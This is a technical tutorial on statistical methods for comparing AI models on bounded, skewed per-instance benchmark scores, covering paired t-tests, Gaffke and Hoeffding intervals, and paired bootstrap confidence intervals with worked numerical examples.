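# Bootstrap confidence intervals and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests for comparing AI models on bounded, skewed per-instance benchmark scores

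## Per-instance scores and what a comparison of two models estimates

A benchmark is a fixed set of instances, such as tasks, questions, documents or queries, on which evaluators score AI models. On many benchmarks, a model gets a score between 0 and 1 on each instance, for example the share of required facts that its answer contains, and evaluators rank models by their average scores. Two models' averages almost always differ, so evaluators need to know whether the gap would persist with a different choice of instances. The textbook method is the t-test, which relies on the average difference between two models behaving roughly like a draw from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Scores between 0 and 1 are often far from normally distributed, and many evaluators use two other procedures. The bootstrap redraws the instances at random thousands of times and records how much the average changes.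 The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the differences between two models' scores with their ranks.

*Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026), a typical case, reports a bootstrap interval for each model's mean over 3,023 dilemmas, then compares models adjacent in the ranking with signed-rank tests because the scores are "bounded in [0, 1] and far from normal". *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the signed-rank test to compare two legal question-answering systems on 117 queries because its hallucination measures are strongly right-skewed. Both reasons concern the shape of the data and do not settle what the comparison is meant to estimate, and the procedures do not all estimate the same thing.

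### A benchmark as a sample

The scores form a table with one row per instance and one column per model. If only those instances mattered, comparing the column averages would be more or less enough. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, states that unless the prompts are a random sample from some larger population, the gap between two models on them is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the benchmark's questions as independent draws from a hypothetical, infinite "super-population".

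*New Report*, a 2026 announcement from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the two targets benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they must also allow for the choice of questions, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not in the wider universe. The fixed set is sometimes the right target. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, mentions important open problems and a driving test whose questions are public. For most benchmarks, though, people want to know how the models would do on the next instance.

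Treating benchmark instances as a random sample is partly a fiction, because benchmark builders rarely have a list of all possible tasks to draw from. The mix of tasks they end up with can determine which model ranks higher. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, give an example from a benchmark for following formatting instructions. Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of the easy questions and 36% of the hard ones, while Mistral 7b Instruct succeeded on 80% and 45%. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Mistral leads by half a percentage point, but if more than about 53% of the questions are easy, Llama leads. A confidence interval or significance test can't resolve this, because the two mixes are different populations and the models' true ranking differs between them.

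### Intervals, p-values and errors

The standard error of an average measures how much the average would vary from one sample of n instances to the next. Evaluators estimate it as the standard deviation of the n scores divided by √n. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent draws from a distribution with finite variance is approximately normal, whatever the distribution's shape. The usual 95% confidence interval is therefore the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

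The "95%" means that if we drew many fresh benchmarks from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true mean. The share that actually do is the method's coverage, which can be lower than 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that intervals based on the central limit theorem are inadequate for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred instances. Published charts often use a confidence level below 95%. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that AI labs that draw error bars mostly draw one standard error on either side, which captures the true value only about 68% of the time.

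A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the true difference between two models is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as far from zero as the one observed. Evaluators commonly reject the null hypothesis when p falls below 0.05. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a Type I error, and with a sound test and that threshold, it occurs in at most about 5% of repeated experiments. Power is the probability of rejecting a false null hypothesis. It grows with the size of the true difference and the number of instances, and shrinks as scores get noisier.

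One of Kotawala's cases shows that a difference can reach significance on a benchmark too small to detect it reliably. On the 10,042 instances of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.46 percentage points. One version of the standard test for right-or-wrong answers gives p = 0.049 and another gives 0.054. Even going by the smaller p-value, HellaSwag has only about half the instances needed to detect a gap of that size with 80% power. Significance at the 5% level requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, while 80% power requires a true difference about 2.80 standard errors from zero. The required number of instances grows with the square of the ratio between these two distances, so 80% power takes about twice as many.

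A comparison can also treat the full benchmark as the population and a small subset of it as the sample. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) examines how far apart two models must be on the full benchmark for the subset to rank them in the same order with a probability of 0.8. If the models are closer than that, the subset does not rank them reliably.

### Why evaluators pair the scores

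When two models answer the same instances, an evaluator can subtract before averaging. The paired difference on an instance is model A's score minus model B's score. The average of the paired differences equals the difference between the two averages, so pairing leaves the estimate untouched. It changes the standard error:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when the two models tend to do well on the same instances. A hard question pulls both scores down, and the subtraction removes that shared part. Dividing each term by n turns the formula into one for standard errors, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' scores:

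SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2ρ · SE(A) · SE(B)

Suppose that A averages 0.73 and B averages 0.70, each with a standard error of 0.02, and that their scores correlate at 0.8. The separate 95% intervals, 0.691 to 0.769 and 0.661 to 0.739, overlap over most of their length, so a reader of the chart would probably call it a tie. An analysis that ignored the pairing would lead to the same conclusion, because it would put the standard error of the difference at 0.028, only slightly less than the difference of 0.03. The paired standard error is √(0.0004 + 0.0004 − 0.00064) = 0.0126. The difference is then 2.37 standard errors from zero (the z-score), p is about 0.018, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.005 to 0.055.

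So overlapping intervals are not evidence of a tie, but if two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) derives this for independent estimates from the inequality √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²) ≤ SE(A) + SE(B). It also holds for paired data, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, whatever the correlation. Requiring the intervals to separate is a very strict test, though. With standard errors of 0.02, they separate only when the gap exceeds 0.078, whereas the paired analysis above reaches significance at 0.025.

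*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) applies the bootstrap directly to the difference between each pair of forecasters, because all of them predicted the outcomes of the same projects. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) likewise compares systems on paired differences per question, so that the difficulty of each question cancels out.

The gain from pairing depends on the correlation between the two models' scores. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing cuts the number of instances needed by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is five at a correlation of 0.8. Across 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, Kotawala found a median factor of 2.15, close to what that formula predicts. In Wang's analysis of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points to reach p < 0.05 without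 pairing, and by 8 points with it. Averaging several answers per problem in addition to pairing lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points, because averaging reduces the randomness in each model's answers, which is independent between the models and so does not cancel in the subtraction.

Miller's illustration of the gain needs a correction. It takes scores spread uniformly between 0 and 1 for both models, with a correlation of 0.5, and arrives at a variance of 1/9 for the paired difference. The formula gives 1/6 − 1/12 = 1/12, which is half the unpaired variance rather than two thirds of it. The slip carries over into planning. The number of instances needed to detect a true difference δ with 80% power at the 5% level is

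n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · Var(A − B) / δ²

For δ = 0.03 Miller's variance calls for 969 questions and the corrected one for 727.

### Three things to estimate

An estimand is the population quantity that a comparison is meant to estimate. Binette and Reiter, who borrow the idea from guidelines for clinical trials, say that an evaluator has to define it by specifying the population, how the data are obtained and handled, the metric, and how the metric is aggregated over the population. Evaluators usually say something about the metric but less about aggregation. At least three aggregations are commonly used to compare two models.

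The **mean paired difference** weights every instance equally. It is the average number of points a user would gain per instance by switching from B to A. That makes it the natural target for someone who will run the model on many tasks and cares about the total score, so that one loss of 0.9 cancels nine gains of 0.1.

The **difference in pooled scores** gives every unit of content the same weight, and so gives large instances more. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, break each reference answer into separate claims and count the share of all claims that a system gets right:

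pooled score = (claims correct, over all queries) / (claims, over all queries)

One part of Shaik and colleagues' benchmark has 120 queries with 5,414 claims, about 45 per query. When claims are pooled, a query with 90 claims counts twice as much as one with 45. The pooled difference therefore measures how many more of all the required facts A would have got right than B. Shaik and colleagues also computed the plain average over queries and got the same ranking of their three systems, but the two methods can rank systems differently on other benchmarks.

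People often call the pooled score a micro average and the instance-averaged score a macro average, but these terms are ambiguous unless the unit is stated. *EgoIntent* (2026), a benchmark built on short steps cut from videos, gives formulas for a micro average that weights every step equally and two macro averages, one that weights every scene equally and one that weights every source video equally. All three can give different scores.

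The **centre of the paired differences** is usually their median. A positive median means that A beats B on at least half of the instances. The signed-rank test's natural target is the pseudomedian, a close relative of the median. The median indicates which model is likely to do better on a single instance picked at random. It suits a user with one task to run, or an evaluator who trusts the score to say which answer is better but not by how much. However, it doesn't take into account how bad the losses are.

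The mean of the differences always equals the difference of the means, but the median of the differences need not equal the difference of the medians. Suppose A scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on three instances where B scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. The differences (A minus B) are 0.1, −0.4 and 0.1, so their median is +0.1, but A's median score is 0.5 and B's is 0.8. A leaderboard of median scores would put B well ahead, although A scores higher on two of the three instances.

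If the paired differences are distributed symmetrically, their mean and median are equal, and the choice between them affects only precision. Without symmetry, the mean and median can have opposite signs. evalstats, a Python package for comparing prompts and models, reports the mean difference by default but lets the user choose the median. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* reports a bootstrap interval for the mean difference beside the p-value of a signed-rank test. These are different pieces of evidence, because the interval estimates the mean, while the test is closer to a test of the middle of the distribution of differences.

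### Bounded, skewed, heavy-tailed

Evaluators use these three words almost interchangeably as reasons for avoiding the t-test. They mean different things and have different consequences.

A score is **bounded** if it cannot leave a fixed range. Scores between 0 and 1 give paired differences between −1 and 1. Bounds limit the variance. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so scores with mean μ have a variance of at most μ(1 − μ), which they reach when every score is exactly 0 or 1. Applying the formula for right-or-wrong scores to fractional scores therefore tends to give intervals that are too wide, as Miller notes about the report on Meta's Llama 3 models. Bounds also limit the effect of any one instance. Changing a single paired difference moves the mean of n differences by at most 2/n, which is 0.002 for 1,000 instances and 0.17 for 12.

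An unbounded metric has no such limit. Binette and Reiter compared two models that predict California house prices, judged by squared error. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which tests a model on each training example after fitting it to the others, picked the worse model in 75% of repetitions. The worse model predicted prices in the negative millions of dollars for a few unusual districts absent from the training sample, and those errors dominated its true average error.

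A distribution is **skewed** if it is lopsided. The usual measure is the standardised third moment,

skewness = E[(D − μ)³] / σ³

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of D. It is zero for a symmetric distribution, and negative when the long tail points towards low values. Bounded variables can be heavily skewed.

A distribution is **heavy-tailed**, in the most general mathematical sense, if its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, so that the expected value of e^(tX) is infinite for every positive t. Some writers use a stricter definition, such as infinite variance. A score between 0 and 1 does not meet any of these definitions, because e^(tX) can never exceed e^t and all its moments, including the variance, are finite. Such scores therefore always meet the central limit theorem's requirement of finite variance, but the normal approximation can still be poor if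 n is too small.

Authors who call bounded benchmark results heavy-tailed usually mean either that a few rare, large differences account for most of the mean, or that a few very long documents or very detailed tasks account for most of the pooled score. The second meaning can be closer to the mathematical sense, because a task's size has no natural upper limit even when its score does. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) instead applies the term to the severity of models' errors, and finds that models with matched accuracy can differ tenfold in their expected number of catastrophic errors.

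In practice, per-instance scores have fairly predictable distributions. With one right-or-wrong answer per instance, every score is 0 or 1 and the paired differences can only be −1, 0 or 1. Averaging repeated answers produces only some scores in between. Wang found that accuracies per question fit a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution well, where p is the model's overall accuracy. This distribution is U-shaped, so most questions are solved either nearly always or almost never. The two peaks were more distinct for better models, while very weak models usually had only one.

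Strong models also score close to the maximum. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, seven of nine models average above 88 out of 100 on the Design tasks. The ten lowest-scoring Design tasks account for 44% of the points lost, compared with 25% for the ten lowest-scoring tasks in the harder Recap set. When scores are near the maximum, most paired differences are close to zero, and any gap between two models tends to come from a few failures.

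Partial credit spreads scores out more when the grader divides an instance into more parts. The second part of the benchmark by Shaik and colleagues averages about 1.4 claims per query, so many of its queries can score only 0 or 1, whereas a query with 45 claims has 46 possible scores. Partial credit also makes it harder to choose a metric. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) sets 28 tasks in particle physics software and records both a partial score and a pass or fail for each. Because each task has its own critical requirements, one answer failed with a score of 0.96 while another passed with 0.79. The system with the most passes did not have the highest mean score.

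### Twelve instances

Suppose two models answer twelve instances. Model A scores slightly higher than model B on eleven of them and much lower on the last.

| Instance | A − B | Instance | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.01 | 7 | +0.07 |
| 2 | +0.02 | 8 | +0.08 |
| 3 | +0.03 | 9 | +0.09 |
| 4 | +0.04 | 10 | +0.10 |
| 5 | +0.05 | 11 | +0.11 |
| 6 | +0.06 | 12 | −0.90 |

The eleven gains sum to 0.66 and the one loss is 0.90, so the mean paired difference is −0.24/12 = −0.02. B therefore has the higher average score, although A scores higher on eleven of the twelve instances. The median difference is +0.055, and without instance 12 the mean would be +0.06. The skewness is about −2.95, close to −3.02, the minimum possible for twelve values. Every difference lies between −1 and 1, so the distribution is not heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense.

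## The paired t-test on bounded and skewed scores

The paired t-test works on the paired differences alone. It divides their mean, D̄, by its standard error:

t = D̄ / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the n differences, with n − 1 in its denominator. The matching 95% interval is

D̄ ± t\* · s / √n

where t\* is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is 2.26 for 10 instances, 2.05 for 30 and 1.98 for 100. The excess over the normal distribution's 1.96 allows for the fact that s is only an estimate. The test rejects at the 5% level exactly when the interval excludes zero, so the two stand or fall together.

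In the twelve-instance example, D̄ is −0.02, s is 0.279 and the standard error is 0.081, so t = −0.25 and p = 0.81, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.16. The t-test gives no evidence that either model has the higher mean. Without instance 12, the mean would be 0.06 with a standard error of 0.01, so t would be 6 and p about 0.0001. That one large loss lowers the mean by 0.08, but it also makes the standard error eight times larger. If a single difference grew without limit while the others stayed fixed, t would approach 1 or −1, because the mean and its standard error would grow in proportion. One extreme instance therefore can't make a t-test significant on its own, but it can easily make a significant result non-significant.

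### What has to be near normal

The t distribution is exact when the differences are normal. For other data, Bowyer and colleagues list two conditions: the sample mean should be approximately normal, and the variance estimate should behave as it does for normal data, including being independent of the mean. Together these concern a single quantity, the standardised mean

T = (D̄ − μ) / (s / √n)

where μ is the true mean difference. The scores themselves don't have to be normal, and neither do the differences. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, likewise say that the t interval relies on the near normality of the sample mean.

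Much practical advice is stricter than this. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to check the data for normality before using a t-test, and to use a rank test if the check fails. But the tutorial also accepts normal-based intervals for moderately skewed data once there are about 30 observations, because the mean is then close to normally distributed. The test and the interval are the same calculation, so a sample large enough for the interval is also large enough for the test.

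Formal tests of normality don't help much either. As Krishnamachari notes, the Shapiro–Wilk test has little power in small samples and detects unimportant departures from normality in large ones. An evaluator who relied on it would tend to keep the t-test on 15 instances, where non-normality can seriously distort the results, and abandon it on 3,000, where the effect is usually very small.

The paired t-test depends on the distribution of the paired differences, so a histogram of the differences is more informative than one of each model's scores. Suppose that the two models' scores are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them on an instance leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Then A − B and B − A have the same distribution, so the differences are symmetric about zero, however skewed the scores are. The legal question-answering study used a signed-rank test because its hallucination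 measures were strongly right-skewed, but the paired differences between such measures can still be symmetric.

The differences can be asymmetric even when the means are equal, though. A might beat B by a little on most instances and lose badly on a few, so that the gains and losses cancel out. The t-test can go wrong when the differences are skewed like this.

### How skewness does harm

When a distribution has a long right tail, the sample mean and standard deviation s tend to rise and fall together. A sample with few values from the tail has a low mean and a small s, so T is far below zero. A sample with many tail values has a high mean, but its large s keeps T closer to zero. T is therefore skewed in the opposite direction to the data.

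The first-order Edgeworth correction, a standard refinement of the central limit theorem, gives the size of the effect:

P(T ≤ x) ≈ Φ(x) + (γ/6)(2x² + 1)φ(x)/√n

Here γ is the skewness of the differences, and Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of the standard normal. Evenly spaced scores, such as right-or-wrong ones, add another term of the same order. The error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, and *A More Robust t-Test* (Müller, 2020) cites a proof that the normal approximation cannot converge faster than this when the skewness is nonzero.

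With γ = 2 and n = 100, the correction at x = ±1.96 is 0.017, so T falls below −1.96 about 4.2% of the time and above 1.96 about 0.8% of the time, instead of 2.5% each. The correction depends on x only through x², so it adds as much to the lower tail as it removes from the upper tail, and the two-sided error rate stays near 5%. But more than four-fifths of the errors are in the lower tail. A one-sided test at the 5% level uses only one tail, so its error rate is about 7.2% if it rejects for low T and 2.8% if it rejects for high T.

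The test's false positives tend to favour the model that wins often by small margins over the one that wins rarely by large margins. Anyone who reads a significant two-sided test as "A is better" is relying on the error rate in one tail, which can exceed 2.5% even when the total is the correct 5%.

The formula also gives a rough minimum sample size. To keep the heavier tail below 3%, n must be at least about 290γ², or about 70 instances for a skewness of 0.5, 290 for 1 and 1,150 for 2. On the 3,023 dilemmas of the social norms benchmark, differences with a skewness of 2 would give tails of 2.8% and 2.2%, so the fact that those scores are "far from normal" is a weak reason to avoid the t-test at that size.

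For twelve instances with a skewness of −2.95, the formula gives a negative probability for one tail, so it can't be used. The coverage can instead be calculated directly by treating the twelve differences as the whole population, each equally likely, which makes the true mean −0.02. A new sample of twelve from this population has a 35% chance, (11/12)¹², of missing the −0.90. Almost every such sample gives an interval entirely above zero, and so a significant result in favor of A, although B has the higher mean. The "95%" interval contains the true mean only about 65% of the time.

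So an extreme instance that the sample missed is more of a danger than one it includes, because the missed instance doesn't affect s. A larger sample helps only if it is large enough to include these rare instances. Chen (2008), in *Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, warns that even for bounded variables and very large samples, the error of the normal approximation can be intolerable when the distribution is highly skewed towards an extreme.

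### Right-or-wrong scores on small benchmarks

Miller argues for basing error bars on the central limit theorem whenever a benchmark has many questions, whether scores are fractional or right-or-wrong. Miller therefore considers bootstrapping unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or estimator is complicated, and recommends reporting the mean paired difference with its standard error and confidence interval. Miller doesn't say how many questions are enough, and HumanEval, one of the benchmarks in the worked example, has only 164.

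Bowyer and colleagues tested this with simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 right-or-wrong questions. They drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, generated 200 datasets for each accuracy and size, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions, 95% intervals for a single model's accuracy contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The shortfall was larger on smaller benchmarks.

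The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, and the failures are worst near 0% and 100%. A model with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of answering all of 100 questions correctly. The standard deviation of its scores is then zero, and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true accuracy. On real benchmarks with 15 and 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found some intervals with zero width and others that extended beyond 100%. With 20 questions, the upper limit exceeds 100% when a model gets 17, 18 or 19 right.

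For a single model, they recommend two replacements for the normal-based interval. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy rather than from the observed accuracy. The Bayesian interval starts from a uniform prior and takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + right, 1 + wrong) distribution. For a model that answers all 20 questions correctly, both run from about 0.84 to 1 or just below, while the normal-based interval has zero width. For two models on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian model that allows for correlation between the two models' answers.

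The paper's evidence on paired comparisons is more mixed than its title suggests. The normal-based paired interval performed badly on small benchmarks when results were averaged over random pairs of accuracies. But when the two accuracies were equal, its coverage was very similar to the Bayesian interval's, and the Bayesian advantage appeared as the accuracies moved apart. Symmetry probably explains much of this, because when two models are equally accurate, differences of 1 and −1 are equally likely and the skewness is zero. The simulations therefore show that the interval can misjudge the size of a real gap, but they are much weaker evidence that the paired test often finds a gap where none exists.

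Most of the simulations also use 1.96 instead of the t distribution's larger multiplier. In an appendix, Bowyer and colleagues tried t intervals for two models with independent answers and found better coverage, but dismissed the intervals as useless because they were wider than 1 on the smallest benchmarks. They reasoned that the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true value. This is true of a single accuracy, but a difference between two accuracies can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the interval that always contains it has a width of 2.

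These results apply only partly to graded scores, which usually have a smaller variance and less skewness than right-or-wrong scores with the same mean. At a mean of 0.9, right-or-wrong scores have a skewness of −2.7, while scores that follow a Beta(9, 1) distribution, becoming steadily rarer below 1, have a skewness of −1.5. By the 290γ² rule, the right-or-wrong scores need about 2,000 instances and the graded scores about 600. This advantage disappears if nearly every graded score is exactly 1, because the standard deviation then depends on a few failures again. The recommended replacements, the Wilson interval and the Beta distribution, don't apply to graded scores because they are built for counts of right and wrong answers. An evaluator with graded scores and a small benchmark needs a method that uses only the scores' bounds.

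### What known bounds buy

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that no useful test of a mean exists without some restriction on the population. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) gives a one-sided form of this result. If a test keeps its Type I error at or below α for every distribution with a finite mean, its power is at most α against every alternative, so it does no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) similarly concludes that, on an unbounded scale, no method can guarantee coverage for every distribution and still return intervals of finite length.

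The reason is again that a sample can miss rare instances. Suppose A beats B by 0.3 on average on some unbounded metric. Now add a kind of instance that occurs one time in a million and on which A loses by 300,000. The mean difference is now zero, but a sample of 1,000 instances has a 99.9% chance of containing none of the new ones. A test that rejects at most 5% of the time whenever the mean is zero can therefore reject at most slightly more than 5% of the time in the original population, where A is better. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) gives the general result that distributions with any given mean lie arbitrarily close to every distribution with a different mean.

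Müller describes two solutions, which are to assume something about the shape of the tails or to assume known bounds. Benchmark scores have known bounds. If A leads by 0.3 on the instances it wins and can't lose any instance by more than 1, it would have to lose at least 23% of instances to cancel that lead. A random sample of 20 instances would miss all of those losses at most about 0.5% of the time.

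The t-test doesn't use the bounds, so it has no guarantee even on bounded scores. In *Exact, narrow and fast*, Abraham (2026) computed the coverage of several 95% intervals for scores of 0, ½ and 1, which are the paired differences of right-or-wrong scores after adding 1 and halving. The table shows each interval's lowest coverage over a grid of 3,321 distributions and its average width.

| Interval | Lowest coverage, n = 10 | Lowest coverage, n = 30 | Average width, n = 30 |
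|---|---|---|---|
| Student's t | 0.118 | 0.314 | 0.251 |
| Gaffke | 0.963 | 0.954 | 0.268 |
| Betting | 0.982 | 0.946 | 0.323 |
| Hoeffding | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.470 |

The t interval's 31% coverage comes from an extreme case in which two models tie on 79 out of 80 instances and the same model always wins the remaining one. The 31% is the probability that a sample of 30 instances includes at least one such win. If the sample contains only ties, the interval has zero width and misses the true mean. A finer grid would include values rarer than one in 80, which would push coverage closer to zero. This worst case is a poor guide to ordinary benchmarks, but it does describe comparisons between two nearly identical models.

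Hoeffding's interval, which dates from 1963, is the simplest that holds for every bounded distribution and every n. For differences between −1 and 1, it is

D̄ ± √(2 ln(2/α) / n)

Hoeffding's interval has a half-width of 0.27 for 100 instances at the 95% level, however the differences are distributed. If the differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the t interval's half-width would be 0.06, and matching that with Hoeffding's interval would take about 2,000 instances. Hoeffding's interval is wider because it allows for the largest variance that the bounds permit, and paired differences rarely come close to that variance.

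*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) gives narrower intervals by adapting to the variance in the data. For each candidate mean m, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on one score after another, at odds that are fair if the true mean is m. A gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so a 95% interval can exclude every m at which the gambler does so. Hoeffding's interval corresponds to one particular way of betting, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out, and cleverer strategies give narrower intervals. A drawback of the method is that its result depends on the order of the instances. The 0.946 in the table is just below the guaranteed 0.95 because of approximations in Abraham's computation.

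Gaffke's interval is the narrowest guaranteed interval in the table. The method adds one imaginary score at the lowest possible value, then averages all n + 1 scores with random weights, where every set of non-negative weights that sums to one is equally likely. The lower limit is the 2.5th percentile of these averages. The upper limit is the 97.5th percentile when the imaginary score is at the highest possible value instead. The imaginary score represents an extreme instance that may be missing from the sample. Gaffke conjectured in 2005 that the underlying test is valid, and Vlassis and Thomas proved it in 2026.

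In Abraham's comparison, Gaffke's interval was on average only 7% wider than the t interval at n = 30, but the extra width depends on the variance. Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) proved in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* that the width approaches that of the normal-based interval as n grows. In their simulations with uniformly spread scores, the interval was about 8% wider than the normal-based one at n = 100 and 3% wider at n = 1,000. For scores bunched tightly around the middle of the range, as paired differences between similar models are around zero, it was 57% wider at n = 100 and 13% wider at n = 1,000.

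On the twelve instances, the t interval runs from −0.20 to 0.16. With bounds of −1 and 1, Gaffke's interval runs from −0.33 to 0.27 and Hoeffding's from −0.80 to 0.76. If two models tied on every one of 100 instances, the t interval would be just zero, while Gaffke's would run from −0.036 to 0.036. Gaffke's is more sensible because a kind of instance that makes up 3% of the population has about a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 100.

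The guarantee requires the instances to be independent, so several questions about one passage can't be treated as separate draws. The instances must also have the same mean. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) notes that if the means differ, the lower limit is valid for the largest mean but not for their average. Instances drawn at random from one population have the same mean, but those in a benchmark with a fixed quota of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks do not.

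## Bootstrap confidence intervals from resampling instances

Gaffke's interval works only for the mean of a bounded score. For a pooled score, a median or a correlation, evaluators usually use the bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods*. An interval must reflect how much a metric would change from one benchmark to the next, but an evaluator normally has only one benchmark. Efron's solution is to treat the observed instances as the population and draw new benchmarks from them.

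### The sample as a stand-in for the population

The bootstrap gives each of the n observed instances a probability of 1/n and treats the result as if it were the whole population. We can then draw as many samples of n instances from it as we like and compute the metric on each. If the observed instances resemble the real population, the metric should vary across these resamples about as much as it would across new benchmarks drawn from that population. The bootstrap thus replaces the whole unknown distribution with an estimate, much as the t-test replaces the population's unknown standard deviation with the sample standard deviation, s. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls this kind of substitution the plug-in principle.

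The bootstrap standard error of a simple mean can be calculated without random draws. Efron's first example is a set of right-or-wrong scores of which a share p̂ are right. Each draw is right with probability p̂, so the variance of the resampled mean is p̂(1 − p̂)/n, which is the textbook formula. For any other scores, the bootstrap standard error is the usual s/√n multiplied by √((n − 1)/n), which makes it half a percent smaller at n = 100. The bootstrap therefore adds almost nothing to the usual formula for the standard error of a mean. It also has the same problem with the model that answers all 20 questions correctly, because every resample is then perfect too and the interval has zero width.

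The resampled values centre on the observed difference between two models, not on the true difference. Hesterberg stresses that more resamples therefore can't improve the estimate of the true difference. They only show the uncertainty in that estimate more clearly.

### The paired algorithm

To compare two models on the same n instances, an evaluator does the following:

1. Compute the metric for A and for B on all n instances and subtract, to get the observed difference.
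2. Draw n instance numbers at random with replacement.
3. Take both models' results on those instances, using an instance twice if its number came up twice, and recompute each model's whole metric.
4. Record the difference between the two metrics.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times.
6. Read the interval from the B recorded differences, for example as their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Bestgen (2022) recommends this procedure in *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* because it works for any performance metric. If the metric is a plain mean, resampling the paired differences gives the same result.

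The bootstrap draws instances with replacement because n draws without replacement would only reorder the original instances, and the metric would never change. With replacement, each instance appears once on average, but a typical resample omits about 37% of the instances and repeats others.

Each resample has n draws because the uncertainty of a metric depends on the size of the benchmark. With 4n draws, the interval would be about half as wide, and it would apply to a benchmark four times as large. Hesterberg suggests doing this when planning, to see how precise a larger sample would be.

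Drawing the same instances for both models in each resample preserves the benefit of pairing. In *TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 403 Earth-science tasks for AI agents, the bootstrap interval for Claude Sonnet 4.6's lead over Qwen3.5-35B in tool use runs from 0.172 to 0.214. Judging by the two models' separate intervals, drawing different instances for each model would have made it nearly a fifth wider. Nguyen and colleagues resample whole tasks rather than the steps within them because steps in the same task are not independent. The same problem arises among tasks that share a source.

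The number of resamples, B, affects only the random error of the simulation. The share of bootstrap estimates that fall below the true 2.5th percentile has a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975 / B). Hesterberg wants this share to land between 2.25% and 2.75% with 95% probability, which takes about 15,000 resamples, and recommends 10,000 for routine use. Older advice was 1,000. Hesterberg argues for more because data are expensive and computing is cheap, so two people who analyse the same data shouldn't get noticeably different answers. Nguyen and colleagues used 2,000. If they ran the analysis again with that many, the limits quoted above would typically move by about 0.001 or less, which doesn't matter for a lead of 0.193 but could matter for an interval that only just excludes zero.

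### Four ways to read off an interval

Several methods turn the distribution of the B resampled differences into a confidence interval. Here D̄ is the observed difference, D̄\* is a resampled one, and q(p) is the value that a share p of the resampled differences fall below.

The **percentile interval** is the middle 95% of the resampled differences, from q(0.025) to q(0.975). It is the most common choice and the one used in *TerraBench*. It is too narrow on small benchmarks because it is shrunk by the factor √((n − 1)/n) and ignores uncertainty in the standard deviation, which the t interval handles with its larger multiplier. Hesterberg calculates that for normally distributed data it misses the true value on each side about 4.8% of the time with 10 instances and 3.6% with 20, instead of 2.5%. An "expanded" percentile interval corrects this by using more extreme percentiles, such as the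 0.86th and 99.14th for n = 10.

Many people use the bootstrap when they have few instances and classical methods when they have many, which Hesterberg calls "backward". The calculation supports this criticism for the percentile interval. Krishnamachari recommends the bootstrap as a default but prefers the t interval when there are fewer than about eight observations and the data are not too far from normal.

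The **basic interval** is easier to justify. It assumes that D̄ varies around the true difference in the same way that D̄\* varies around D̄. If D̄\* rarely exceeds D̄ by more than 0.05, then D̄ should rarely exceed the true difference by more than 0.05, so the lower limit is D̄ − 0.05. In general, the interval runs from 2D̄ − q(0.975) to 2D̄ − q(0.025), which is the percentile interval flipped around D̄.

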